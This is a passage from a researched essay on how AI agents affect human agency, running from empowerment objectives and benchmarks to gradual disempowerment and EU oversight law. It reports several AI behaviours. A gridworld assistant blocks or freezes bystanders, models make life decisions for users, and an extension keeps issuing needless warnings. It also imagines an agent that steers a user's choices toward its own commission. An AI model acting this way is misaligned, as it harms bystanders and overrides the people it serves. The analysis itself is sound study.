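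They took programs that had already been written and cut each one at a random point. From there, they trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation that satisfied this condition:

```
−log p(continuation | text so far) < η
```

A language model supplies p, its estimate of how likely the continuation is, and η sets how high that estimate must be for the assistant to write the continuation. In a letter to the care company, such an assistant might write "Thank you for your letter of 3 June. I am writing to" and leave the rest to Ana's father.

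Eighteen programmers tried Empower and an untrained version of the same model limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained model. People accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. In a larger test, another language model played the programmer. Its success rate on hard problems was more than twice as high with an assistant trained with Empower as with the strongest alternative.

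So an assistant that does less can be more useful and more welcome. But the study measured how people liked and edited suggestions, and didn't test whether they had more say over the finished program. Predictable steps can also matter. Ana should offer her condolences to a neighbour herself, even if they are entirely predictable. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could carry out actions they can tell a user would predictably take, but by that rule an agent that had seen Ana click "approve" two hundred times would stop asking for her approval.

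### Options that are not worth having

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer useless options to useful ones. They imagine someone with four possible goals and three moves, and count every distinguishable sequence of events, not only the end result.

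One assistant blocks all four goals but gives the person a board of seven switches that do nothing for any of them. At each move she can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which makes eight possibilities per move:

```
8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences    log2(512) = 9 bits
```

The other assistant freezes the switches and makes every goal reachable. She can reach any of the four goals at the first, second or third move, or reach none:

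```
(4 × 3) + 1 = 13 sequences   log2(13) ≈ 3.7 bits
```

The assistant that helps her loses by more than 5 bits, and adding switches or moves can make that margin arbitrarily large. A firm could similarly offer Ana forty display settings but only one care home.

An alternative from Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham is to list the goals someone might have and ask how likely she would be to reach each one if she tried. The board of switches then gives her no power at all. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues link the two measures through "goal revelation", which is how much an onlooker could learn about a person's goal from what happened. Under certain assumptions, including that no outcome satisfies two goals at once:

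```
floor set by how attainable the goals are ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment
```

Making goals attainable therefore guarantees at least some empowerment, but empowerment doesn't guarantee that goals are attainable. Goal revelation isn't a safe target either. Suppose Ana's father has one button for the garden and one for the dining room, and each works 90% of the time. An onlooker learns 0.9 bits about where he wanted to go. If someone swaps the wires, the onlooker still learns 0.9 bits, but Ana's father never gets where he wants. He would soon learn to press the other button, but he might not if the effects took years to appear, as they do with many real choices.

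Measuring attainable goals is clearly better than counting outcomes, but it again raises the problem of who chooses the goals. A software firm's list might include the garden and the dining room but leave out going home. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of these measures is a safe objective for an AI system. They suggest using logs to estimate how much power a product's users retain, but warn against using that estimate as a training signal.

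### When helping one person disempowers another

Ana's agent also affects other people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises earlier work on empowerment for leaving out people's limited rationality, whether they reach their goals, and how to combine the power of several people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures how often ignoring the last of these does harm.

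Yang and colleagues put three simulated characters in a small grid with walls and movable boxes: a user, a bystander, and an assistant trained to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less effective empowerment than it did with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each kind of assistant and compared two training objectives. The results are the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

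| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no reason to harm anyone. In one layout, it stopped on the spot the bystander was trying to reach. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because moving it would never help the user. This second case is a much less clear harm than freezing the bystander, because it counts as disempowerment only against a debatable baseline, an assistant that acts at random and might have moved the box by luck.

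The results also favour empowerment as an objective. The most powerful assistant harmed bystanders far less often when trained to empower the user than when trained to infer the user's goal. Yang and colleagues think this is because a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment calculation already assumes the bystander will move about.

They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Giving both people equal weight is also hard to justify in general. When Ana's agent reserves the last room in a good home, another family loses an option, and few people would hire an agent that gave strangers' interests the same weight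 as their own. Ana's father is different because the agent is supposed to act for him as well.

### What developers promise and what models do

The companies that train AI agents have begun to make commitments about human agency. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value.

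Mitelut and colleagues could welcome the separate mention of agency but would worry about relying on a user's intentions. If those intentions have narrowed over a year of advice, following them faithfully may conflict with concern for her agency. Serving what people *value* leaves some room for a model to detect this conflict. Still, the document only states an aim, and tests are needed to show whether models meet it.

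*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is such a test. It covers six behaviours that should support human agency. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from invented users, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones after a quality check. Another model marked each reply from the tested models out of ten, taking off points for listed faults. The averages below cover 25 models.

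| Behaviour | What the invented user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
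| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the model become a partner or a financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something crucial | 24.2% |

No company's models did well on every measure. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest, at 25.1%, on not trying to change users' unusual values. They averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8% for xAI's models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% on the same measure, which means it almost always decided for the user.

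Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Newer models did better at asking clarifying questions. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81%. Those three came out in mid-2025, before OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models people use now behave.

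To check the marking, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. The model's marks agreed with their average rating better than individual raters agreed with one another. The marks are therefore about as fair as those a group of ordinary people would give, but people disagree a lot about what supports agency. The tests also cover only single replies in English to invented users, whereas the depletion argument concerns effects over months.

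The six behaviours reflect two ideas of support. Leaving someone's love of palindromes alone respects what she wants, while refusing to be her partner goes against her wishes for her own good. xAI's models did well on the behaviours that mostly involve going along with the user and worst on the two that most require pushing back. Researchers also disagree about clarifying questions, which Sturgeon and colleagues reward but Ellis and colleagues designed Empower partly to avoid because they interrupt people. It therefore makes sense to follow Sturgeon and colleagues' advice and treat the scores as a diagnosis rather than a ranking.

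### Questions instead of nudges

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, argues that people face a dilemma over whether to accept AI help. Modern life presents more choices than anyone can handle, so a person who refuses help may lose agency by becoming overwhelmed and ineffective. But if she accepts it, she may lose autonomy because the software quietly sets her priorities, which he calls "autocomplete for life".

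Koralus mainly criticizes the *nudge*, which influences what people do by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. An employer who enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out is nudging them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped popularize the idea, argues that nudges are unavoidable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus replies that many ways of presenting a choice make little difference, and that an arrangement nobody designed differs from one that a planner designed to get a result.

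He also argues that AI makes nudging more dangerous. Everyone can see the same warning label on a fizzy drink and argue about it, but if each person's software nudges them differently, nobody can easily tell what is going on. Nudges also depend on someone's assumptions about how the world works. For much of the last century, many employees had pensions that required no decisions. When the schemes changed, people who had never needed to plan were poorly prepared to start. If software arranges most choices, people could lose practice at planning in many parts of life at once.

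Koralus proposes agents that question people instead of steering them. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the important questions but doesn't try to convert them. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks about someone who looks at a stopped watch that shows twelve and believes that it is noon, which happens to be correct. Most people decide that this isn't knowledge and change their view. Although the tutor raised the question, the new view is theirs because they reached it by their own judgment.

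Koralus calls the aim *erotetic equilibrium*, a state in which your judgment would survive the relevant questions if someone raised them. You can reach it without going through them all. For example, if you have stocked your fridge carefully, you can eat what you find there without thinking it over, and the choice would probably hold up if you did. This test is similar to asking whether Ana would stick with a home after hearing the best case for another, but its questions cover more than rival options.

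Questions can also steer people. Koralus gives the example of a food delivery app that displays the question, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" This may make a hurried customer afraid of missing out, which isn't a reason they would accept on reflection. He therefore requires that the agent itself seek the truth and aim to help the user reach a stable judgment. He also proposes that users own and control their agents, keep their deliberations private, and choose among competing sets of questions from communities they trust.

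Users would probably find that first requirement hard to check. An agent might ask Ana "Have you thought about how often your brother will visit?" to help her think, or because it earns a commission on the home near her brother. In Anthropic's coin-flip trial, none of the expert analysts suspected that their agent had a fixed position. Control over the agent would help Ana more than the agent's good intentions, because she could switch to another set of questions and see whether her answer changed. Koralus offers no trial of such an agent. He cites an experiment in which talking to an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but that AI was trying to persuade them.

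### Students who were asked to think first

*The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (Fan, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) studied eighteen graduate students who used ChatGPT for a programming or writing task, first on its own and then with ChatWise, a browser extension that reads each request and responds with advice or questions. If a student asked for options, for instance, ChatWise might ask what they had already considered. The researchers analysed 185 of these exchanges, along with the students' comments and their designs for a better version.

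Some students valued the interruption. One said it helped them "snap out of autopilot mode", and another said it reminded them to try using their own knowledge first. Others ignored it, typically when they wanted complete code, a full draft or a change of wording. One student had already solved the problem and wanted help with a formatting error, but ChatWise still showed a red warning about asking for direct assistance. Another followed ChatWise's advice to break a problem into steps and then got the same criticism for each step.

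Students had little interest in reflecting once ChatGPT had given them an answer, and 10 of the 17 individual designs showed the advice before the request went to ChatGPT. Students also wanted to minimize the advice, return to it later, say how much they already knew, and argue with it.

Fan and colleagues distinguish control over how a task proceeds, which thinking one does oneself, and how the AI takes part. A compulsory pause may increase a student's control over her thinking while reducing the other two. This is the paradox in the paper's title, and it happened to the student with the formatting error. How often it happens is unclear, because the study was a small design workshop for people who already knew a lot about AI. It also didn't measure what anyone learned. In an earlier field study, students wrote good requests more than twice as often with ChatWise, so at least some of the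 friction seems worthwhile.

### What friction costs, and who should decide

*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests matching the friction to the task. People could delegate routine, low-risk and reversible tasks almost completely, while learning, health, emotional support and high-stakes decisions might call for explanation, consent or a human being. This fits what people say they want, since most answers in Wheeler and colleagues' survey fell between full automation and none. This approach would also spare Ana the hundreds of pointless questions that lead people to click without reading.

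When an agent judges whether an action is reversible, it should ask what could happen before anyone notices a mistake, as well as whether someone could correct it. Ana could have reinstated her father's carers in two minutes, but nobody could undo the day he spent on the floor. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time, as people do in their relationships. This would suit slow changes, such as Ana's growing habit of choosing by distance, better than a question at every step. Every few months, her agent could show her what she has been choosing and ask whether those choices still reflect what she cares about.

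The hardest case is a person who doesn't want the effort of deciding. Suppose Ana types, "I'm exhausted. Just pick a home and I'll go with it." A model would score higher on HumanAgencyBench for leaving the decision to her. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that nobody should rely on a current model for a major decision after one short exchange, and that a person has less agency if she isn't the source of her actions. But Ana has already decided to rely on the agent. A refusal overrides that decision and leaves her, still tired, with a choice she may now make badly or not at all.

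An agent that won't offer an opinion treats the user as someone who can't hear advice without obeying it. A good solicitor will usually tell a client what she would do in his place and why, then wait for his instructions. An agent helping someone choose a home could do the same by naming the one it would choose, giving the strongest reason against it, and pointing out that the room will still be free in the morning. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models typically hesitated and then recommended something anyway, which lowers their score on the benchmark. That penalty seems too harsh if the recommendation comes with honest reasons and leaves the last step to the user.

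If Ana asks again after hearing all this, and the choice affects only her and is easy to undo, the agent should probably choose. If it kept refusing, it would impose the developer's idea of a self-governing life on someone who has thought about it and wants something else. The choice of her father's home doesn't meet these conditions, because he is the one who will live there. The agent can ask "What does he say?" before it books without overriding Ana, because she had no right to delegate his answer.

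The same goes for help he receives directly. Ding and colleagues describe an older person who misses a dose of medicine. Software can send another reminder and a robot can bring the tablets, but neither has information about whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or has decided not to take them. If Ana's father forgot, a reminder helps him do what he meant to do. If he has decided against the tablets, he may need to talk to his doctor, and a louder reminder every ten minutes would only wear him down.

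## Collective agency: companies, states and human control

An AI agent could leave Ana all her own decisions without giving her any say in those that no single person makes. Her father's care depends on a company, on the council that pays part of his fees, and on the state that regulates both. If AI agents do more of the work in these organisations, the people who depend on the organisations could lose influence, even if each person keeps full control of their own software.

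### How a group can have a view of its own

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent if it forms views about the world, has aims, and acts on those aims based on its views. A care company can meet this test, unlike a bus queue, because it may aim to expand into the next county, believe that land there is cheap, and continue the plan after every director who adopted it has left.

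List and Pettit use a puzzle called the discursive dilemma to argue that "the company believes" is not just short for "most of the directors believe". Suppose three directors are deciding whether to replace the night carers with a monitoring system that calls a nurse when something seems wrong. All three agree that they should do so if, and only if, the system is as safe as the carers and costs less.

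| Director | Is it as safe? | Does it cost less? | Replace the carers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owen | Yes | No | No |
| Priya | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the board votes on the conditions and draws the conclusion, the company will replace the carers, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. If the board votes only on whether to replace the carers, they stay, but the company can't explain why, because a majority thinks the system is safe enough and a majority thinks it is cheap enough.

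The trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can meet all of these demands at once when the questions are connected in this way:

- it works for every consistent combination of views that members might hold;
- it counts all members equally;
- it settles every question by the same rule, looking only at members' answers to that question;
- it always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.

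A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give up one of the others, and many groups let their answer to one question depend on what they have decided about the rest.

The company's view depends entirely on what the directors think and how they combine their votes, so it doesn't require a separate company mind. But you can't work it out by asking the directors only about the carers. A sceptic could call the result the output of a rule rather than a belief. Even so, a union official who wants to know whether the carers will lose their jobs would do better to study the board's procedure than to poll the directors.

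The dilemma also shows how much power lies with whoever writes the agenda. An AI agent that prepared the board's papers could determine the result, without writing anything false, by choosing whether the board votes on the two conditions or on the conclusion. If the three directors had all consulted the same model beforehand, their three votes might reflect only one opinion.

### Companies and AI systems compared

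In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List pointed out that companies and AI systems raise similar problems. Both can be non-human, goal-directed agents that affect people's lives. We already let companies own property and sign contracts, and we hold them responsible when they do wrong. List tentatively concluded that AI systems might also, under certain conditions, qualify as responsible agents with limited rights and legal personhood.

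His practical advice was more cautious. He argued that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone else has accepted liability. The second option could deal with much of the responsibility gap without settling the philosophical questions. For example, the firm behind Ana's agent would have to accept liability for wrongly cancelled care before it could sell an agent that could cancel care.

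The comparison fails on accountability, because companies are held accountable largely through the people in them. If a court rules against the care company, its directors may lose money and suffer stress. A nurse can refuse an instruction she thinks is dangerous, and a clerk can leak a memo. An AI agent has no members who could do these things. A fine on Ana's agent would fall on whoever funded its account, and the firm could delete the agent and start an identical copy a minute later.

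List could answer that lawmakers might require an AI system to carry insurance, and that engineers might one day build a system that can judge right and wrong. Insurance would compensate Ana's father, but it wouldn't let anyone object beforehand. A system with real moral judgment might object, but nobody should design the law around such a system until it exists.

The comparison also treats companies and AI systems as separate, although companies are starting to consist partly of AI systems. The care company might replace its night carers, then its schedulers and complaints clerks, and then let agents prepare everything the board reads. It would still be a group agent with the same name and legal duties, but it would have hardly anyone left who could refuse an instruction or feel ashamed of one.

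### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something like this could happen to whole societies, without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work, votes and consent.
2. AI systems can increasingly replace what people contribute.
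3. Competition pushes companies and states to make the replacement.
4. So institutions may stop answering to people, even if each AI system does what its operator asks.

A government that taxes wages needs a healthy and educated workforce. If it relied on taxes from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to fund schools and hospitals. Voters could try to correct this, but Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human control in one part of society to spread to others. Companies can use their wealth to gain political influence, and AI-made news and entertainment can change what voters ask for.

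#### Being needed and being served

The argument is only that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Ana's father seems to be a counterexample, since he hasn't worked for fifteen years and the council still pays part of his fees. Societies also look after children and people too disabled to work. A defender can reply that Ana's father votes, that his children vote and pay taxes, and that nearly everyone expects to be old. Law and ordinary decency must explain some of this support too.

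Slavery is a more awkward case. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, and the law protected the owners. So being needed gives people influence only when they can withhold what others need, by striking, emigrating, refusing to fight or voting a government out. This qualification makes the premise more plausible, and it suggests giving closer attention to what people can still refuse than to how much work they do.

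Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest thing to a historical test, because their governments rely less on taxing their citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally cause dictatorship. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government needs taxpayers less, but Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and a state with very capable AI might not.

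#### Work, votes and consent

Work is the easiest of the three to replace, but even there the evidence is mixed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Running a council involves much open-ended work, so this gap is a reason to doubt that AI could replace the people who do it, though better models could close the gap.

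*AI as Social Technology*, an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". One reason to agree is that an office does more than process information. When a council can fund a day centre or a bus route but not both, someone has to decide whose needs come first, and the losers have to accept the decision. An AI system could propose an answer, but residents might not accept that it had any right to choose.

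In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. If that happens, people will still have work they can withhold, but how much leverage this gives them will depend on the job. An engineer who can shut down a scheduling system has real leverage, unlike a clerk who clicks "approve" and whom the company could replace by changing a setting.

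No AI system can vote unless the law changes, but voters could still lose power. Elections could keep their formal authority while the real authority moves elsewhere, for instance if ministers could no longer run the health service without one supplier's AI agents.

The most dangerous effect of replacing people with AI may be that rulers no longer need their consent. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey, police to make arrests and officials to process the paperwork, and some of those people have refused. Obedient software in these jobs would remove a protection that no constitution fully replaces. This risk grows as AI systems become more obedient.

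#### The pace of change

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI could transform society and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI capabilities improve. In medicine, for example, AI might find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want faster trials and better institutions, and think society's resilience deserves far more attention than it gets.

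This is a good objection to anyone who expects companies to hand everything over within a couple of years. Slow change gives voters and regulators time to see what is going wrong. The objection is weaker against an argument about gradual loss, which could unfold over thirty years. Competition may also push slow adopters to move faster, since a care company that keeps its night carers may lose contracts to one that doesn't.

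Some of the bottlenecks also give people power. A clinical trial is slow partly because patients must volunteer, doctors must agree to take part, and a regulator must be convinced, and any of them can refuse. Speeding up the trial could save many lives but, depending on how it is done, could also take away someone's power to refuse. Kapoor and colleagues favour reforming institutions over leaving them alone or letting technology displace them, so they could accept a simple check of asking who would lose the power to stop the process under each reform.

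#### Obedient systems and bad outcomes

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) explain how systems that do as they are told can still produce a result nobody wanted. In their imagined example, three booking systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom reservations so that their own users always get a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices because demand looks high. By the end of the evening, "fully booked" restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner. Trivedi and colleagues also cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating.

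People would notice the empty tables and could fix the problem with a booking deposit. The disempowerment argument depends on a problem that is harder to fix because the people who could change the rules have lost the power or the wish to do so. One reason to worry about this, according to Trivedi and colleagues, is that developers can update a model in days, while legislation and new skills take months or years. Kapoor and colleagues find the slowness of institutions reassuring, but this difference in speed makes it look more like a weakness.

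Another objection is that obedient systems still obey someone. If the owners of AI companies end up with all the influence, a few people will have gained power over the rest, but humanity as a whole won't have lost it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition constrains owners too, since an owner who puts people before profit may soon lose most of what they own. That seems right for a struggling care company but doubtful for a monopoly, and Ana's father would have no more say in either case.

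Loyal AI advisers might warn people in time. Ana's agent could tell her that the company was removing everyone she could complain to. But she could do little on her own, because the company can afford to lose one customer. Agents would help more if they put her in touch with other families and helped them agree on a demand. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a real possibility, but the argument for it doesn't show that it is likely. Its likelihood depends heavily on whether people use AI to organise or only to manage their own affairs.

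### Evidence that would count for each side

Both sides expect little to change at first, so present conditions provide little evidence for either view. Their predictions differ more clearly for places where institutions have come to need people less but people's legal rights have stayed the same.

| What to look at | Expected if people are losing control | Expected if the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
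| Strikes at companies that rely heavily on agents | Work carries on and little changes | Work still stops, because agents depend on people at important points |
| Public services in states that rely less on taxing wages | They get worse for those with nothing to withhold | They go on following votes and the law |
| A system that many people object to | It stays, because the institution can't work without it | The institution changes or withdraws it, if slowly |
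| Jobs after agents take over routine work | Few of them include a power to refuse | Many of them involve setting aims and controlling systems |

A fall in the share of national income that goes to wages would support Kulveit and colleagues' case less than it might seem to, because voters could still tax the rest and spend it as they chose. The case would become much stronger if public services then declined against voters' wishes. It would look weak if, for twenty years, heavily automated countries answered to their voters as well as other countries did.

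Catching the process early would be difficult, because a company might not find out that it could no longer run without its agents until it tried. It would be worth switching a system off for a planned day now and then to see who could still do the work.

### What law and official advice require

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which would probably include one that a council uses to decide who qualifies for publicly funded care, but probably not Ana's own agent. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively. The people doing so must be able to:

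- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. For some systems that identify people from their bodies, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

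These duties concern what the overseer is *able* to do. Enabling a clerk to stay aware of automation bias doesn't guarantee that she'll avoid it, and a stop button is of little use if she can't tell when to press it.

The duties also don't apply yet. Under the original Act, most of them would have begun on 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force six days before that. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some new prohibitions took effect earlier, on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*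 by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that the EU shouldn't weaken its existing laws. They say lower-risk uses of AI may move faster, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, to depend less on foreign suppliers, and to learn from incidents and near misses.

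The statement is nonbinding advice. It calls AI an exceptional technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor call it a normal one, but the two camps differ less in practice because both want institutions that can notice failures and recover from them. They disagree more sharply over whether to hold the technology back while those institutions improve.

DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from a small American nonprofit, asks whose agency the advisers mean. It imagines a clerk in a housing office who oversees a system that ranks applicants. She sees a one-line reason beside each name and may move anyone up or down, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. She can't see what the ranking left out, and the applicants can't speak to her in terms that would affect the ranking. A rule that protected her power to move applicants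 up or down might do nothing for the applicants themselves.

### What large companies disclose

Very few companies say publicly whether they think their use of AI threatens human agency. *Unmitigated?* examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including all of the top 100, and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. A company counted as acknowledging a risk even if it didn't describe a response.

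| Risk | Share of the largest 100 that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| Concentration of power among those who control advanced AI | 0% |

All four companies that acknowledged loss of human agency were in the information sector, which covers software, telecommunications and media. An estimated 0.4% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged it (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 3.1%). The researchers checked every company in the top 100 but only a random 100 of the other 900. They found four in the top 100 and none in the sample, so 0.4% is both the estimate and the minimum, but they may have missed a few among the companies they didn't check.

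Nearly a third of the top 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk, so silence on this one isn't surprising. But how often companies mentioned a risk had no detectable relation to how much harm 272 experts in a separate study thought it was likely to do between 2025 and 2030 (Spearman's rho −0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). The experts put concentration of power among the five most severe risks.

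A company may be managing a risk that it doesn't mention in its annual report, or doing nothing about one that it describes in detail. The sample also excluded several developers of the most capable AI systems because they weren't publicly listed. Companies write annual reports mainly for investors, who may lose no money when customers lose agency and could profit from a concentration of power. So there is little reason to expect companies to use voluntary reports to warn the public about the risks discussed here.

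Compulsory reporting might do more. The researchers cite evidence that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report emissions. Lost agency is much harder to measure than emissions, but a care company could at least report how many decisions its AI agents made, how often staff overruled them, and how many employees had the authority to do so.

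### Many overseers and one system

Suppose Ana's council uses an AI system to place older people in care homes, and fifty clerks oversee it with all the powers in Article 14. The system gives extra weight to homes near a main hospital. Nearly every placement is defensible, and the clerks correct the few that aren't. After five years, the village homes have closed because nobody sends them residents, although the council never voted to close them and no clerk made a mistake.

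The clerks protected people from bad placements, but they had no say over where the county would have care homes. Residents hold that power collectively and exercise it through the council. A right to override the system in a particular case doesn't include a right to change the weight it gives to hospitals. Requiring a second clerk to check each case, as Article 14 does for biometric matches, would catch more errors but wouldn't change the weighting.

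Individual overseers still matter to collective power because they can act together. If all fifty clerks refused to approve another placement until the council discussed the village homes, the council would have to listen. A law that requires human overseers therefore keeps at least some people in a position to refuse, which is what they are losing according to the disempowerment argument. This safeguard works only if the clerks can see the overall pattern, still know how to place someone without the system, and can stop it without risking their jobs.

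Residents also need power over the system as a whole. Liu and Xu hold that society should choose an AI system's central aims together rather than leave them to programmers. In the council's case, elected councillors would vote on how much weight to give to hospitals, relatives and village life. They would need regular figures from someone other than the supplier on where the system was sending people, and a realistic way to change supplier or manage without one. The European advisers' call for independent evaluation and less dependence fits these needs better than Article 14 does.

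A vote like this can go wrong in the same way as the care company's board. Most councillors might accept each weight on its own but oppose closing the village homes, which the weights together would lead to. They would find that out sooner if they also had to vote on the likely closures. Elected politicians collectively adopted the AI Act and then postponed it, so collective control doesn't guarantee that people will use it well.

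Ana's father could ask a clerk to move him to the home in the village where he grew up, and under Article 14 the clerk could agree. If the home has already closed, he will need a councillor.
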